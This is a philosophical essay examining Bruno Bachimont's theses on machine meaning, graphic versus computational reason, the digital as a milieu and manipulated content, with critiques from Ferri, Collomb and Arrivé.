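Bachimont applied his thesis to artificial intelligence in 2020, when neural networks were already very successful. He calls it a sophism to infer that a machine needs intelligence for certain tasks because people do. The machine can succeed by artifice, through an enormous number of stupid operations. He considers this stupidity a virtue, because a machine that does not think as people do can surprise them and give them things to think about. He had already put this idea into the title of *Artéfacture* (1995).

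So far, the thesis concerns only how results get their meaning and sets no limit on what machines can do. The 2021 article takes the same view of computed texts. A machine cannot speak to people, but it produces texts that seem to require an answer, and people treat them as if the calculation had given them meaning. This describes well how many people use language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue it, although Bachimont published the article more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

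Both articles also make claims about performance that no longer hold. In 2020 Bachimont says that machines succeed at isolated tasks, and in 2021 he uses the gap between computation and meaning to explain why it is so hard to build tools that recognise the meaningful parts of a text. As of December 2026, language models do this routinely. AI systems also complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their proofs are counterexamples to the idea that calculation can only return what people already know, because nobody knew them beforehand and a computer can check them line by line.

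Bachimont's contrast between working from the parts and working from the whole is part of the trouble. A language model starts with small pieces of text, but it recalculates what each piece contributes based on the pieces around it, so "denies" can have one effect in a hospital record and another in a police statement. Every step still manipulates numbers without regard to meaning. Bachimont could call the result an approximation of reading, but the approximation is now so good that this description no longer helps predict which tasks a machine will fail at.

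He was also only partly right about which workers machines would replace. He expected machines to replace people where institutions had already made the work mechanical, and compared moving figures in a spreadsheet to pushing wagons in a mine. For complex problems he recommended relying on people, because they can deal with the unexpected. His prediction fits much office work, but research mathematics was never mechanical in this way.

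None of this affects his claim that there is no meaning for a machine, since he can describe any success as a calculation that people then interpret. But people do not always interpret the result before it takes effect. One program can write code, another can test it and a third can put it to use, without anyone reading the code. Bachimont anticipated this in 2020, when he described calculations triggering further calculations with nobody judging whether they were relevant. He thought people would be unable to understand or control the resulting system.

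## The digital as a medium of thought, and how readers responded

Bachimont denies that anything has meaning for a machine, but he thinks working with machines may change how people think, as writing did. Most people need paper to do long division, for example, even though paper doesn't understand arithmetic.

### Graphic reason

In the 1970s the British anthropologist Jack Goody argued that writing not only preserves speech but also lets people arrange words in space. His French translators called the resulting ways of thinking *la raison graphique*, or graphic reason. In his 2004 habilitation, Bachimont takes three forms of graphic reason from Goody: the list, the table and the formula.

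Making a list requires taking items out of the flow of speech and deciding which belong together. Bachimont's example is Latin grammar. A reader who finds *rosa* and *rosae* in a text can copy them one under the other, notice that they are forms of a single word, and arrive at the idea of a declension. People could write Latin without that idea, since they needed only a letter for each sound. The concept results from gathering the words, whereas Kant held that any such gathering requires concepts. Bachimont also wonders whether the ancient picture of the universe as an orderly cosmos was a by-product of making lists.

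A table relates items in two directions at once. Suppose a nurse mentions that there was a fever in room 4 on Thursday, in room 1 on Monday and in room 2 on Tuesday. A colleague turns this short list into a table:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | fever | | | |
| Room 2 | | fever | | |
| Room 3 | | | | |
| Room 4 | | | | fever |

The fevers lie on a diagonal, as if an infection were moving one room along each day. There is a gap at room 3 on Wednesday, so the colleague may now ask whether anyone took that patient's temperature. An attentive listener could have worked this out from the nurse's remark, but it is much easier to see on the page. The diagonal also depends on the order of the rows, and would probably disappear if the colleague had listed the patients alphabetically.

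The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in this way when he predicted unknown elements from the empty places in his periodic table. Bachimont mistakenly gives uranium as the example, but chemists had known of uranium since 1789. A correct example is gallium, which a French chemist discovered in 1875 and which had roughly the properties Mendeleev had predicted.

The formula lets people reason by the form of the signs and ignore what they stand for. A pupil can solve *x* + 3 = 5 without knowing what *x* counts. Bachimont sees Hilbert's formal systems and Turing's machine as descendants of the formula, so in his view computing grew out of writing.

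### Computational reason

Writing fixes speech as text, and Bachimont holds that calculation does the reverse, because a program is a fixed text that unfolds as a sequence of events. Sound recordings and films already set the pace at which people take in their content, and he thinks the digital isolates the principle behind them.

What people gain, he proposes, is systematic exploration. A program can go through a whole space of possibilities and test each one against a criterion. It could, for instance, generate every route by which an infection might have passed between the patients on a ward and keep only the routes that fit the dates of the fevers. From this idea Bachimont derives three forms to match Goody's:

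| Graphic reason | What people can do with it | Computational reason | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Sort things into classes | Program | Specify a path through every case |
| Table | See a system and predict a missing entry | Network | Follow exchanges between the entries |
| Formula | Reason without attending to meaning | Layer | Work without attending to the calculations underneath |

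Bachimont describes the network as a dynamic table. On the ward, each new fever might change the estimated risk for the neighbouring rooms, and then for the rooms beyond them. He says a large network is a labyrinth to someone with only pen and paper, but becomes intelligible once a machine can run through its possible states. Layers reduce complexity in another way. A doctor can sort patients by temperature without knowing how the database stores them, and the database's programmers don't have to think about voltages in the processor.

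Bachimont believes that graphic reason encourages people to see the world as classes and hierarchies, while computational reason encourages them to see it as programs running and interacting, not always coherently. He illustrates this by contrasting the classification of species with the genetic code.

The genetic code is an awkward example for Bachimont's claim. Biologists borrowed the language of codes and programs to describe it, but textbooks print it as a table of 64 entries, which is a clear case of graphic reason. People also started thinking about networks without machines. In 1736 Leonhard Euler proved with pen and paper that no walk could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once. The claim is more plausible for networks such as the Web, which are too large for anyone to trace by hand.

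Bachimont also overstates his case when he describes a program as a means of certifying what will happen and eliminating uncertainty. Turing's work implies that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so sometimes people can only run a program and wait. Programs' exploration of possibilities is also often far from systematic. Chess programs, for example, have to search selectively because they cannot examine every possible game.

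### What would count as evidence

In 2004 Bachimont presents these ideas as a proposal. He asks what the basic structures of thought "would be" if computing had effects like those of writing, and he introduces his three forms with "we propose". But shortly afterwards he writes that these forms are fundamental and already affect how people think. He supports this with illustrations rather than a study of people who use computers.

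The history of mathematics offers some support for systematic exploration. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. But the question was over a century old, and mathematicians had already planned to attack it case by case. The computer let them finish that work, which is less than giving them a new concept.

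The study of chaos comes closer. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from slightly rounded figures and got completely different weather. Henri Poincaré had described this kind of sensitivity decades earlier, so people could conceive of it on paper. But it became a large field of research only once they could run the equations and watch the results. This fits Bachimont's general view that a new support opens possibilities without determining what people do with them. A stronger example would be a concept that nobody had reached, or perhaps could have reached, without calculating machines.

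Psychologists could also test the claim directly, and research on writing suggests how. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script outside school. They reported in 1981 that knowing the script helped with particular skills involved in using it, while the broader gains that scholars had attributed to writing were mostly associated with schooling. A similar study of computational reason would have to separate the effects of using computers from those of education. It would also have to state in advance which problems people should solve differently when no computer is available.

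### Why the digital is a milieu

By 2016 Bachimont was calling the digital a milieu as well as a technique. In his lecture slides *Numérique et littératie*, he describes a milieu as something people act through. A carpenter who puts down a hammer can still talk to a customer, but an office worker who gives up digital technology loses the letters, the calendar, the accounts and most ways of reaching anyone.

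Every kind of content can take the same binary form. Bachimont compares the digital to money, which allows people to exchange goods that have nothing else in common. He also recalls the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody steps into the same river twice. A Web server may assemble a page for each visitor from stored data and details of the visitor's browser, so two people who visit the same address can see different pages.

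In 2004 he had given another reason, which was that the digital joins the control of physical systems to the manipulation of signs. His example of control is the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine. Two metal balls hang from hinged arms that spin with the engine. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens, so the speed stays roughly constant.

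In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used differential equations to describe governors, which regulate an engine's speed. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow analysed this kind of feedback in terms of information, laying a foundation for cybernetics, the study of control and communication. A governor's spinning balls take very little energy from the engine, but their height depends on its speed, and the valve responds to that height. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature in the same way, with quite different parts. Once engineers think in terms of information, they can see that the two devices have the same function.

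Watt's governor controls an engine's speed by feedback through a mechanical linkage, without using numbers. Bachimont's point is that when engineers replace the linkage with a program, people can use a representation of the engine to operate it. A sensor measures the speed as a number, and the program compares it with a target and adjusts the valve. The same number can also go into a maintenance record, a graph or a model of the engine.

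Bachimont had seen something similar with television archives. On a digital system, the software that plays a programme can also use its index, so viewers can go straight to a particular sequence. Indexing used to mean filling in a card about a whole tape, but now it means attaching notes to moments within the programme. He admits that many objects, such as cars, remain non-digital, but their makers increasingly design and build them with digital tools.

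A drawback of this milieu is that a calculation hides its data in the result. In 2016 Bachimont observes that when people gather items in writing, each item remains visible, however odd the combination. Anyone can see the three fevers in the table above, but if a program gave the ward a risk score of 0.7, no one could see the fevers in that score. Clerks who worked out averages by hand hid their data in the same way long before computers, so calculation itself causes the problem, and the digital has made calculation far more common.

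### "It has been manipulated"

The French critic Roland Barthes wrote that anyone looking at a photograph assumes "that has been", because light from the thing photographed once reached the film. In 2004 Bachimont proposed that the corresponding assumption about digital content is *ça a été manipulé*, "it has been manipulated".

Bachimont starts from the link between calculation and discrete units. People divide a sound or an image into units so that a machine can calculate with them, which also lets people rearrange the units at will. The final file keeps no record of the operations that produced it, just as no one can tell from the number 12 whether it came from adding 7 and 5 or multiplying 3 by 4. Bachimont concludes that a digital document has no memory, and that digital images are closer to painting than to photography. That comparison still holds up, now that programs can generate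 a convincing photograph of an event that never took place.

"Manipulated" can mean two things. Every digital camera processes the light it records without deceiving anyone, while a forger changes a picture in order to mislead. Bachimont conflates the two when he calls the digital "the falsifiable and the always falsified". His claim that nobody can tell whether someone has altered a document is also too strong. Forensic analysts can sometimes find where a forger pasted part of one compressed image into another. A publisher can also release a short code calculated from a file, and readers who repeat the calculation will get a different code if even one digit has changed. This second method depends on a record kept outside the file, so a weaker version of his claim survives, namely that nobody can establish from a file alone that it is unaltered.

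### Disorientation

A milieu full of recombinable content contains more than anyone can take in, and Bachimont expects this to disorient people. Drawing on the philosopher Henri Bergson, he argues that computers did not cause this disorientation, because thinking is disorienting by nature. An animal that reacts at once to a threat has nothing to decide. The more a creature can consider things that are distant or absent, the less its situation determines what it will do, and the more it has to hesitate.

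Digital technology greatly increases what people can consider, but it also removes boundaries that once helped them. When photographs were on film, videos on magnetic tape and texts on paper, people usually dealt with one kind of content at a time. Bachimont uses "disorientation" to mean giving up on interpretation altogether, rather than failing to understand a difficult text, because there is so much material that no attempt seems likely to succeed.

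He blames two fantasies for making this worse, that keeping the original words of every exchange will preserve what they meant and that stored facts can be free of interpretation. A project team that saves every message may believe both, and find five years later that nobody knows which messages mattered. Systematic exploration alone doesn't help, because a search that misses nothing may return thousands of messages.

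Bachimont's remedy draws partly on philology and hermeneutics, which establish where texts come from and how people can interpret them, and partly on rhetoric. He relies on the historian Mary Carruthers, who described how medieval readers trained their memories. For example, they numbered the psalms and their verses and learned to move among them at will. Bachimont is interested in the stock of texts and arguments these readers shared, which let each recognise what was new in another's work as a variation on something familiar. He wants engineers to build paths to such shared points of reference, and his slides end with the engineer and the rhetorician of the digital.

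The remedy is attractive, but Bachimont's account of the milieu suggests why it is hard to apply. If everyone sees a different page, people have fewer texts in common to start from. Someone would also have to choose the shared references. Bachimont appeals to authorities that a community accepts, but this does not settle what to do when the community is divided.

### How readers have used and criticised the idea

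There seems to be no review of *Le sens de la technique* online. Fabien Ferri's review is of Bachimont's unpublished 1996 thesis. The evidence of the book's reception therefore comes from writers who have used Bachimont's ideas. Two of the three discussed here, Ferri and Cléo Collomb, have ties to his university at Compiègne.

Ferri (2020), in *De la raison graphique à la raison computationnelle*, stresses continuity, maintaining that computational reason is essentially graphic reason set in motion by a support that can calculate. He relies on Bachimont's texts of 2004 and repeats the mistake about uranium. He also suggests a fourth graphic form, the diagram, such as the square that logicians use to show which statements contradict each other. The graphic forms then no longer match the three computational forms one to one. Bachimont does not name a computational counterpart for the diagram,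 but simulation would be a candidate, since he describes it as a genuine experiment on inscriptions whose results can differ from what people expect.

Bachimont agrees that computing descends from writing, so the dispute is over whether it has become something else. He can point out that writing arranges space while a program governs time. But a patient enough person could carry out any program with pencil and paper, so any break between writing and computing must lie in what people can finish and observe within a lifetime. Ferri may concede most of Bachimont's case with the phrase "set in motion".

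Collomb (2017), in *Faire compter les machines*, does see a break. She thinks computing develops the formula so radically that its nature changes. She also cites pages 167 and 168 of the 2010 book for the idea that a computer systematically explores a vast but finite set of possibilities. This is good evidence that the book includes the main idea of computational reason, which Bachimont had already announced in the title of a 2000 essay.

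Collomb's purpose is different from Bachimont's. Yves Jeanneret and Emmanuël Souchier, who study writing on screens, had argued in 1999 that a machine functions but does not act. Collomb replies that machines act in their own way, and she distinguishes their "calculation-writing" from the "text-writing" of humans. She argues that binary code owes its form partly to the needs of machines, and connects this with exploration, since each digit offers only two possibilities. In the 1946 report she quotes, Turing gave a simpler reason for using binary, which was that electronic equipment could easily produce and distinguish two sizes of pulse.

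Collomb goes further than Bachimont in saying that a machine interprets the sign it scans, because the sign informs it which operation to perform. He could answer that the sign triggers the operation by its form alone, as a key turns a lock. Her argument doesn't need this claim, because Bachimont accepts that formats shape what people write and read. That is enough to justify her interest in bugs, which make the workings of a machine visible on the screen. Her example, a faulty view from Google Earth, fits the idea of exploration rather poorly, because the program makes such views by stretching photographs over a model of the ground. But it shows that the picture has several sources.

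The most direct criticism comes from Arrivé's *Du caractère fétiche des techniques numériques* (2015), which appeared in the same issue of *Interfaces numériques* as Bachimont's article on the digital milieu. Responding to a 2006 text by Bachimont, Arrivé credits him with identifying what is specific to digital techniques but objects that he deals only with their cognitive side and leaves out the social one.

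Arrivé starts instead from the computer, which can carry out any formal procedure because it runs one universal procedure that can execute all the others. Every use of a computer therefore has a concrete side, such as calculating a stock index, and an abstract side that does not depend on the content. He finds the same double nature in commodities, which people put to particular uses but exchange without regard to those uses. In both cases, he argues, the abstract side comes to dominate. This drives people to formalise one activity after another, and they attribute to the technology a power that comes from their own collective action.

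Bachimont can reply that he narrowed his subject on purpose. In 2004 he distinguished techniques that transform materials, techniques that organise people and techniques of inscription, and said he would concentrate on inscription. But he also said that the three depend on one another, and he never explains why institutions have adopted computers so widely. He later compares the digital with money, which comes close to Arrivé's argument, but he uses the comparison to explain how one kind of content can become another and does not discuss there who profits.

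Arrivé's own explanation is also incomplete. A computer's ability to run any procedure does not explain why a particular hospital buys one, or why it automates admissions first. To explain that, someone would have to examine the hospital's budget, legal obligations and staff. Bachimont's notion of external coherence, whether a device fits the setting in which people use it, allows for that kind of inquiry, though he does not carry it out.
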